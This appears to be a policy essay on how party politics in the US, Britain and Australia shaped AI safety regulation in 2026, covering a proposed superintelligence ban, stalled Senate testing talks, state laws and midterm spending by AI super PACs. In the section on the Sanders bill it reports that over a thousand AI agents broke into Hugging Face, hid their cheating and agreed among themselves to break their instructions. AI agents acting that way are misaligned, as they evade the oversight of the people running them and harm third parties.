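Left-wing and right-wing respondents didn't differ in how much they supported regulation or in which kind they preferred, although the researchers had preregistered the prediction that people on the left would be keener on government rules. How risky people thought AI was made more difference than their politics.

American polls have usually found Democrats keener on regulation than Republicans, but both results can be right. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on the left or right by their views on income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and didn't ask which party they supported. A low-tax voter would count as right-wing whether they admired or disliked Trump. The proposals also came without the names of parties or leaders, so the survey measured what people think before they hear a party cue.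 Like the study of speeches, it covered harms at work, in policing and in war, not human extinction.

### The United Kingdom

In Britain, support for strict rules on advanced AI comes from several parties, while the Labour government is more cautious. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on it together with similar American legislation. Sanders and Greg Casar, both on the left, proposed the American ban, whereas the British bill attracted some support from the right.

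*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill. They included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, as well as Liberal Democrats and Scottish nationalists. The signatories are a small share of the 650 MPs and several hundred peers, and a few Conservative signatures don't show what the party's leadership thinks. The government said it didn't support the bill, and an ordinary MP's bill rarely becomes law without government support.

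Ministers took a different approach. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister told Parliament that Britain should develop and benefit from the most advanced AI, but that the ability to control these systems had to advance along with them (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). When Goldsmith asked what the government was doing about international rules on superintelligence, it replied that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence: International Cooperation*). Oversight at the point of use works better for a hospital's diagnostic software than for a model that escapes during testing, before anyone uses it.

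In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, listed ten gaps in British AI rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found, for example, that Britain had no legal powers to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development. The same month, Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, obtained the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems.

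On 30 November Burnham moved some way towards them. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said that humans must always keep control of it. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four guardrails, including independent expert checks on how developers manage risks. At home, he asked the labs to be transparent and offered them the help of the government's AI Security Institute, but he didn't announce a law requiring them to accept testing. His approach resembles Trump's order on voluntary testing, though Burnham talks much more about losing control of AI.

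The argument over data centres follows a more familiar division. In August Zack Polanski, leader of the Green Party of England and Wales, called for a freeze on approving new ones in England, except for small sites serving local people. *Greens call for temporary ban on new data centres* (Eardley and Belli, 2026) reported that he was worried about water and energy during a drought. Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres* (2026) also quotes him accusing Labour of putting "AI tech billionaires" first. The government replied that a pause would be "a disaster for jobs and national security". In September it also refused a pause in its reply to Cottle-Hunkin's petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*.

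The Greens' argument about water is weaker than it sounds, at least for now. Eardley and Belli cite an estimate that data centres use about 0.2% of the drinking water supplied to non-household customers in England. The figure is only an estimate because the sites don't have to report what they use. The argument about electricity is stronger. The Scottish Greens' *Stop hyper-scale data centres in Scotland* counts 24 proposals for large sites that could together draw up to 6,000 megawatts, more than one and a half times Scotland's peak demand, though developers may never build many of them.

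British Greens have also made a charge similar to regulatory capture. Barber (2026) reported in *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’* that 84% of ministers' meetings on data centres were with businesses or trade associations. The figure shows who met ministers, but not whether the meetings changed what ministers did.

### Australia

The Australian Greens also want a moratorium. Their *Moratorium on AI Data Centres Now* calls for an immediate halt to what it describes as a rush to build, because "we need to take the time to get this right". As in Britain, the demand comes from a party to the left of the governing one.

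One of Chueri and Törnberg's examples is a 2026 speech by a speaker from Australia's governing Labor Party, who linked AI to risks for employment or creative work and wanted tighter limits. A single speech isn't party policy, but it fits their finding that social democrats both worry about AI and promote it.

### Why the United States might be different

Some of these differences could come from the United States' two-party system, its campaign money, its weak party discipline and the fact that most of the labs are based there. These explanations are inferences that neither study tested, and the United States differs from other countries in too many ways for a simple comparison to separate them.

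In a country with only two large parties, people are more likely to treat one politician's proposal as the position of half the country. Polanski can demand a moratorium without committing Labour to it, and voters who want one can choose the Greens. When Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, demands one, Republicans can attack every Democrat for it. But factions within the American parties partly fill the role that small parties play elsewhere, and Sanders makes much the same case against data centres as Polanski does.

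Most frontier labs are American, so the US government can give them orders, and American firms would bear much of the cost of strict rules. Britain is home to Google DeepMind but has little power over the other labs, which gives Burnham more reason to want an international agreement. The seven-country survey fits this explanation, since people in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were the only ones who didn't prefer international rules. But countries that don't lead in AI also worry about falling behind. The British government said that a pause on data centres would send investment abroad and leave the country dependent on foreign computing.

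Britain limits campaign spending by parties and candidates, whereas American super PACs can spend without limit. A British MP who signs a letter against superintelligence therefore has less reason to fear heavy hostile advertising than a candidate for Congress does. This might help to explain why many national Democrats hesitated for most of 2026. It can't explain Hawley's hostility to AI companies, because industry money should make Republicans friendlier to them.

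Weak party discipline better explains Hawley. American senators answer to their own state's voters, and can write bills with the other party and oppose their own president without losing their seats. In Britain, party leaders can suspend MPs who vote against them, and an MP still suspended at the next election can't stand as the party's candidate.

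## Has party conflict made AI safety policy worse?

American politicians can cross party lines more easily than British ones, and in September 2026 several tried to do so on AI safety. Congress still hadn't passed a safety law by early December. Party conflict is an obvious suspect, but to judge whether it did any damage we need some idea of what good policy-making would have looked like. Four tests seem reasonable:

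- A proposal addresses the danger that its supporters name.
- Politicians judge a claim by the evidence for it, whoever makes it.
- The details are workable, so that companies and officials can tell who is breaking the law.
- The law can survive a change of government.

Agreement between the parties isn't one of the tests, because both parties can agree on a bad law or on doing nothing.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

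Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. When Sanders announced the plan three weeks earlier, he cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that over a thousand agents took part in the attack, and that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Loss of control, the danger the bill is meant to address, had therefore already occurred on a small scale.

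The bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on advanced systems, meaning those trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the pause would cover many more models than that law does. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

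The most disputed part covers systems that aren't superintelligent yet. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for use only inside a lab. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

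Reason objects that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier labs develop today. The sponsors' press release said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the bill's list. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but its argument relies only on the bill's text and the sponsors' statements, so supporters need to answer it.

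They could answer that the bill should outlaw today's models if those models already have dangerous abilities. That position is consistent, but the law would be much broader than most people would expect from the words "ban superintelligence". It is also hard to see how a lab could comply without withdrawing its best products. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A lab might be able to train a model not to resist shutdown, but removing its ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, since that work uses the same programming skills that customers pay for.

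The penalties make the vague wording more serious. According to the summary, people would face up to 20 years in prison, comparable to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing about a serious risk. A manager whose model makes researchers somewhat faster would have to guess whether a jury would call that "greatly". American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The ban on possession could also apply to safety researchers who keep a deceptive model to study it, so they would need a clear exemption.

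Some AI lab employees endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

Party conflict probably contributed to the bill's faults. Sponsors who don't expect a bill to pass can use it to state a position and have less reason to fix the definitions. In November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. A narrower bill would be an improvement, but the original uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so any new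 version would need a measurable limit. The evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration. The new bill would have to specify whether such acceleration is legal and who measures it.

### Why the testing plan stalled

Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's plan for mandatory testing and reporting had a better chance. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Thune, the Republican majority leader, said that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me", according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). Trump, however, saw no need for Congress to act.

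Besides tests, the senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

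A duty of care avoids the main problem with the Sanders and Casar bill, because nobody has to define superintelligence. Courts have long decided what counts as reasonable care, and the standard can rise as the science improves. But there is little agreement yet on what reasonable care means when a lab trains a frontier model, so a lot would depend on the commerce secretary. Under Trump, that official would answer to a president who didn't want the law.

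Senators in the talks disagreed almost immediately about how far the bill should go, and Maria Cantwell, the lead Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised concerns in public (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, and Klobuchar both said the committee wouldn't act before the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

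Trying to override state laws probably made agreement harder, because many Democrats had already refused to exchange them for weaker federal ones. But there were also disagreements within each party, between the Democrats Klobuchar and Cantwell and between Thune and Trump. The election then gave Democrats a reason to wait, because from January they will control the committee, probably with Cantwell as chair, and can write a stronger bill. That bill will still need Republican votes to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

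Stanciuc (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress had no timetable for voting on the Sanders ban or on two proposals from Republican senators, Josh Hawley's safety bill and a planned bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana for an AI "kill switch". Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

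A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 shows what a more careful approach might look like. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would have set up a testing programme and required, within 360 days, a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight based on the results. The programme would also have considered "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A Republican senator was therefore willing to consider state ownership, as long as evidence came first.

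### Johnson's summit and Gallego's committee

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected calls for an emergency moratorium on AI development. Basu reported that Johnson said on 13 September he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but that his first step would be a summit of political leaders and the heads of the major labs.

Johnson's caution is a fair response to the Sanders and Casar bill, which has the kind of faults that come from writing rules before deciding what they mean. It is a weaker reason to delay a reporting law. Congress can require labs to report dangerous test results before it knows how to solve the problem, and the reports would help it find a solution. The guest list for Johnson's summit also included no independent scientists, so politicians would have heard about the risks mainly from the companies they were considering regulating.

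Basu also reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI with subpoena power. A committee can't make a lab safer by itself, but it could obtain documents about models that labs use only internally and make executives answer questions under oath. The Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, without the president's signature, so Gallego's proposal avoids the risk of a veto, which every other federal measure discussed here faces. However, members might use televised hearings to embarrass each other's donors instead of learning about AI.

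### How Trump's position changed

Trump dismissed the warnings in early autumn. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

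His tone then softened. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

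The September remarks fail the test about evidence. "Negative forces" and "globalist scheme" describe the people giving the warnings and don't address whether a model could escape human control. By November Trump accepted that there was something to manage and disagreed about the remedy, which is an ordinary political disagreement. It isn't clear what changed his mind, if anything did. The talks with China may have mattered, and so may the election, since a candidate can lose votes by calling a popular fear a hoax.

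He had still made no new law. Task forces, executive orders and informal pressure on the labs all depend on the president, so the next president could drop them on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order.

### What passed in the states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
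|---|---|---|
| Final vote in the state Senate | 29–8, September 2025 | 58–1, June 2025 |
| Democrats' seats in that chamber | 30 of 40 | 41 of 63 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

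The 29 votes in California could all have come from Democrats. In New York, at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators must have voted for the Act, which Democrats wrote, because it received 58 votes and there were only 41 Democrats. The Republicans voted for an earlier and somewhat different version, because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the Act closer to California's before she signed it in December 2025.

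These laws are workable. A company can tell from its accounts and computing records whether it has to comply, and an official can check whether it has published a plan. The laws address the danger less well, since a lab can publish a weak plan, follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model. The maximum fines are also tiny compared with the cost of training such a model.

Much of the argument over the California law took place within one party. A Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, the stricter bill, and Governor Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. He then asked experts for advice, and their report influenced SB 53. Quiet expert work can lead to legislation, although in this case it followed a public fight. Jacobson and colleagues cite a study of state AI laws in which one-party control of state government didn't appear to explain which states adopted them, though the party and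 ideology of individual legislators mattered more over time.

The two laws' future depends mostly on Congress, since Trump can't repeal them by executive order. The Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, and the House proposal, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have done so for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the House version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bipartisan support would have made the House bill easier to pass, but the bill could have left the country with weaker protection than before.

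Newsom, by contrast, signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti noted that possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing out AI plans, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his the same week. These Democrats had a reason to regulate AI because they might run for president.

### What happened with climate change

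Climate change is the best-studied case of a scientific warning that became a party issue in the United States. In the late 1990s about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans (Dunlap and McCright, *A Widening Gap*, 2008). The scientific evidence had become stronger in the meantime, so Republicans weren't simply responding to it.

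Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, compared decades of American news coverage with polls to find out why Republican voters became more sceptical about climate change. For much of that time, Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican ones. Republican voters seem to have become more sceptical partly in reaction to hearing Democrats support action, and not only because their own leaders told them to doubt climate change. This method can't fully separate cause from coincidence, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that a famous Democrat would win people over by talking about AI risk.

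In an experiment reported in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) described climate policies to Americans and varied which party was said to have proposed them. Both Democrats and Republicans supported a policy more when they thought their own party had proposed it. Most Republicans in the research also accepted that climate change was happening, so disbelief in the science explains only part of their opposition.

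Climate and pollution laws also illustrate that laws passed with support from both parties can last longer than those passed by one. Congress passed the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which cut the pollution that causes acid rain, by 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. A Republican president signed them, and they are still law. In 2022 Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy with no Republican votes, by 51 to 50 in the Senate. Three years later Republicans cut back many of those subsidies, also by 51 to 50, in the tax and spending bill that had earlier included the proposed ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed.

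The comparison isn't entirely fair, because acid rain was a cheaper problem to solve, and that could explain both the large majority and the law's survival. Waiting for agreement on climate also had drawbacks. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The two parties agreed, and as a result the United States never ratified the Kyoto treaty. The 2022 law at least paid for three years of construction.

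AI had not become as partisan an issue as climate by late 2026. Republican leaders still disagreed with each other about AI, whereas most of them had ended up on the same side on climate. But the party gap on whether AI is moving too fast jumped between the summer and September, which resembles what happened to climate opinion in the 2000s.

### The harm and the good

Party conflict can damage policy by tying safety to unrelated disputes. The Sanders and Casar bill does this less than the data-centre moratorium, which also depends on labour and environmental laws. But the bill would create a new cabinet department, which Reason sarcastically called the natural solution to saving humanity. A Republican who fears superintelligence would have to vote for a larger federal government to do anything about it. In the Senate talks, safety became tied to the argument over state laws, so a senator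 could have wanted every test in the draft and still voted against it over state laws.

Party conflict can also make leaders reject a claim because of who makes it, as Trump did in September. But party loyalty didn't stop everyone from listening. That month Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Sanders also attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon.

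Party conflict can also draw attention to AI safety, because a party that wants to win an election will publicise a subject that experts have been discussing among themselves for years. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called a meeting to decide what to do about AI, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make it a priority. Those efforts might lead to votes for regulation in the new Congress. But party conflict can't be credited with starting them, because they followed a researcher's resignation and the labs' own calls for a slower pace.

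Opponents also read a bill more carefully than its supporters do. Reason's analysis found problems that the sponsors needed to know about, whatever its author thought of regulation in general. But such criticism improves a bill only if someone fixes the problems. Casar's interest in a smaller bill suggests that he might, but the reason he gave was the chance of Republican votes, not any fault in the original.

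### Other reasons for the deadlock

Congress might have failed to act even if the parties had got on well, possibly because of lobbying. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that politicians in both parties are afraid of the industry's election spending, although most of their voters want action. The evidence about voters is a Politico poll that asked people to imagine they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. 62% said they would stop and hope that other labs did the same (66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans).

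The survey question told respondents to assume that the warning signs were there, so even people who think the real risk is tiny could answer "stop". Wilkins is therefore wrong to take the result to mean that most people would end the whole AI build-out if they could. Fear of attack ads probably made politicians more cautious, but it doesn't easily explain why the Senate talks stalled in a month when the heads of several large labs were asking for restraint.

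Uncertainty explains some of the delay better than party conflict does. Researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and tests for dangerous abilities are still immature. A legislator could reasonably hesitate to vote for prison sentences on that basis. But uncertainty is a reason to collect information, so it can't justify delaying a law on testing and reporting.

Fear of China also affects some proposals more than others. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledged that some critics objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement, and Sanders compared that effort to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The disagreement over a pause is a serious one about strategy, and it would exist without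 political parties. Concern about China applies much less to testing, which might delay a model's release by weeks.

The president's opposition probably explains more than any of these. Basu blamed both sides, saying that Trump wanted to build AI faster with fewer rules, while Democrats distrusted the labs but were split over what to do. Basu thought this divide made agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress. But even if the Democrats had agreed on a plan, senators would have had little reason to make painful concessions on a bill they expected the president to veto. Trump's opposition is partly a party matter, because Republicans who would override a Democrat's veto may not override his. But it also comes from his view of AI as a race, which Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, doesn't seem to fully share. If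 the president had wanted the testing plan, Thune and Klobuchar would still have had to settle the dispute over state laws, but they would have had a much better reason to try.

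## Should people worried about AI risk work through the parties?

If Trump is the main obstacle to a federal safety law, people who want one must change his mind, find enough Republicans to override his veto, or wait until 2029. Some advocates want to keep AI safety out of the headlines, some want to court politicians in both parties, and others want Democrats to adopt the issue and use it to beat Republicans. The November 2026 midterms were the first general election in which well-funded groups tried the bipartisan and Democratic strategies on AI.

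### Keep it quiet and technical

Congress passes many laws that hardly anyone hears about. When voters aren't watching, legislators gain little by attacking the other party's idea, and they can trade votes over the details. Political writers sometimes call this "Secret Congress". Idaho's law on court software passed unanimously in a similar way, after the argument moved from racial bias to open records.

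People who favour this approach expect AI to become a party issue once enough voters care about it, whatever advocates do. So they would first pass what legislation they can, and ease partisan tension when they get the chance.

The approach suits measures that depend on expertise, such as a bigger budget for the federal body that tests models. It suits a pause much less, because the companies would fight one hard, and lobbyists do well when the public isn't paying attention. It may also be too late to keep AI out of public debate, which both the president and Senate candidates had joined by the autumn of 2026.

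### Court both parties

The case for working with both parties rests largely on vote counts. Democrats will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto. Laws that both parties voted for are also harder to repeal.

Advocates might not need to win over most Republicans to protect public support. In the experiment on oil drilling, people followed the better argument unless the parties were both far apart and internally united. A few prominent Republicans who favour testing could keep the party's voters from seeing opposition to it as the Republican position.

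A bill that both parties can accept may be weak, and advocates need people whom conservatives trust. In online debates about AI safety, some argue that the movement's early closeness to Democrats alienated Trump's supporters, and that it should hire more people from the right. Others reply that these choices made little difference, because any issue this big was going to divide the parties.

### Make one party own it

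Egan's research on issue ownership supports a more combative plan, since parties in power prioritize the issues they own and Democrats are about to control both chambers. A party that expects to win votes with AI will keep talking about it. If Republicans lose seats over AI, those still in office will have a reason to change their position.

However, a party that benefits from an issue may prefer to leave it unresolved. In February 2024 Senate Republicans blocked a border bill that one of their own senators had negotiated, after Trump, then running for president, urged them to reject it. Democrats may have had a similar motive in September 2026, when they blocked Jon Husted's bill on data centres' power costs five weeks before his election.

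### Does a popular issue gain from partisan support?

Opponents of partisan campaigning fear that AI safety will become polarised like climate policy, where Republican voters seem to have become more sceptical partly because they kept hearing Democrats call for action. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, Garrison (2026) thinks this fear is mistaken for an issue as popular as regulating AI companies, because taking up a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse.

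Garrison wants large audiences to hear about AI risk, and many of the largest belong to partisans. Garrison supports funding both right-wing and left-wing groups, and argues that most will accept money from a donor who also funds the other side, unless the donor is as famous a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch. The main target is Trump, who Garrison thinks may be the only person able to bring about a freeze on frontier development.

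The post gives four examples, and they support the argument to different degrees.

- **Tariffs.** Trump backed down under heavy partisan criticism. But when he paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025, a week after announcing them, bond prices were falling, and investors probably worried him more than Democrats did. A freeze on AI could also frighten investors, and Garrison admits that it will be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market.
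- **Minneapolis.** Trump also retreated over his deployment of federal immigration agents in the city. No market forced him to, so this fits better, but agents had shot and killed two people there, which would have caused an outcry whatever Democrats did.
- **The border.** Republican attacks on Joe Biden's unpopular border policy didn't push him to loosen it. He in fact tightened the asylum rules in June 2024. This is the best of the four examples, though it took Republicans more than three years.
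- **Flock cameras.** When Senator Bernie Sanders came out against these cameras, which record passing cars' number plates, many right-wing users of X wrote that they disliked him but agreed. People who lost interest in the cause because Sanders supported it would have had no reason to post.

Verasight's experiment on public ownership is a more direct test of whether partisan support harms a popular cause. Adding Sanders's name cut Republican support from 59% to 48%, which is evidence that it can, though nearly half of Republicans still supported the idea.

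The climate comparison is also flawed, because many climate policies raise the price of fuel or electricity, while most voters would never notice the cost of testing AI models. But the broad agreement of the late 1990s didn't protect climate policy.

Garrison's argument also depends on which policy the advocates want. In Verasight's survey, 80% of Republicans would let the government block a risky AI system, but in Politico's survey only 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. A partisan campaign for testing therefore looks safer than one for the freeze Garrison hopes to get.

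### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Four groups did most of the campaigning over AI. They worked through super PACs, which can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The table is based on Gage's guide, which covers results up to 6 November.

| Group | Main funders | What it wanted | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation, and one federal law overriding state laws | Lost three competitive races; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
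| Public First | Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers; Anthropic itself funds a linked non-profit | Binding rules for frontier labs, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees; two unions of teachers and professors | To make AI-industry money "politically toxic" | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | To make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry | All six of its targets lost |

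The first two groups worked in both parties. Leading the Future had one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Public First had Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on elections, and that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

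Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Their group and Guardrails Alliance are closest to the strategy of making AI safety one party's issue, although Guardrails also opposed a Democrat.

In Gage's count, the industry's committees spent $27.9 million and the safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million. Public First probably spent most of the $44.4 million. Sledge found that the two big networks, Leading the Future and Public First, put $50.7 million into primaries, where each party's voters choose its candidate. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, which left about $18 million for primaries, so Public First must have spent the other $33 million or so. That leaves at most $12 million of the $44.4 million for Public First's general-election campaign, its allies and the two populist groups.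 These figures come from different trackers, so the division is rough.

### Why one count is $72 million and another $250 million

Gage's two figures add up to $72.3 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million, but $170 million of that was cryptocurrency money, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a more exact figure from White's tracker, $79 million across 68 seats. The remaining difference of about $7 million is probably because the two trackers include different committees.

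The combined losses of crypto and AI committees are a misleading measure of how AI money did. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that these committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which Husted lost to Sherrod Brown. The total also includes both Leading the Future and Public First, which wanted opposite things.

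### The fight over Alex Bores

More than a quarter of the AI money went to one race, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblymember behind the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

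A primary is easier to interpret than the general election in one respect, because all the candidates belong to the same party and a national swing can't decide it. But this one wasn't a clear success for either side. The industry helped to defeat a well-known author of AI rules, but the winner also supports AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost. The industry's spending may still have frightened politicians it never targets.

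The industry's committees were more cautious after that. Sledge calculated that by late October the AI committees had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future finished with over $20 million unspent and said it would be back for 2028.

### Florida's 25th district

In Florida's 25th district, the industry network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety network backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but his win looks much more like another Democratic victory in a very good year for Democrats than a victory for light regulation of AI.

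The other races that Gage lists for the two networks follow the same pattern. The table leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Its Democrats who won | Its Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 1 of 8 |

A candidate's party predicts the result almost perfectly, and knowing which network supported the candidate improves the prediction very little. Public First won more often than Leading the Future in these races mainly because it supported more Democrats.

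If Public First's aim was to have Republican candidates who would support safety rules, some of its defeats were partial successes. White reports that it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in a Republican primary in Alabama. He won the nomination but lost to a Democrat. Public First's one Republican winner, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, also received $263,000 for his primary.

The two networks' results can't show whether voters like a safety message, because the networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). These Republicans' losses don't prove that courting both parties has failed, but the new Congress will have fewer Republicans who owe anything to the safety movement, and any law will need Republican votes.

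### How impressive is 11 out of 11?

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together did campaign on AI, and all ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost (11 if Husted, whom both groups count, is counted twice). But nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in that election. A group that had opposed Republicans over an issue unrelated to AI would also have looked successful.

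The base rate, or how often such candidates lost anyway, shows how successful it would have looked. Suppose Democrats won 42 of the seriously contested Republican seats. The number of seats that were seriously contested is a matter of judgement, so the table uses three possible totals.

| Contested Republican seats | Share that Democrats won | Expected defeats among nine random targets | Chance that all nine lose |
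|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 7.6 | 21% |
| 60 | 70% | 6.3 | 4% |
| 80 | 53% | 4.7 | 0.3% |

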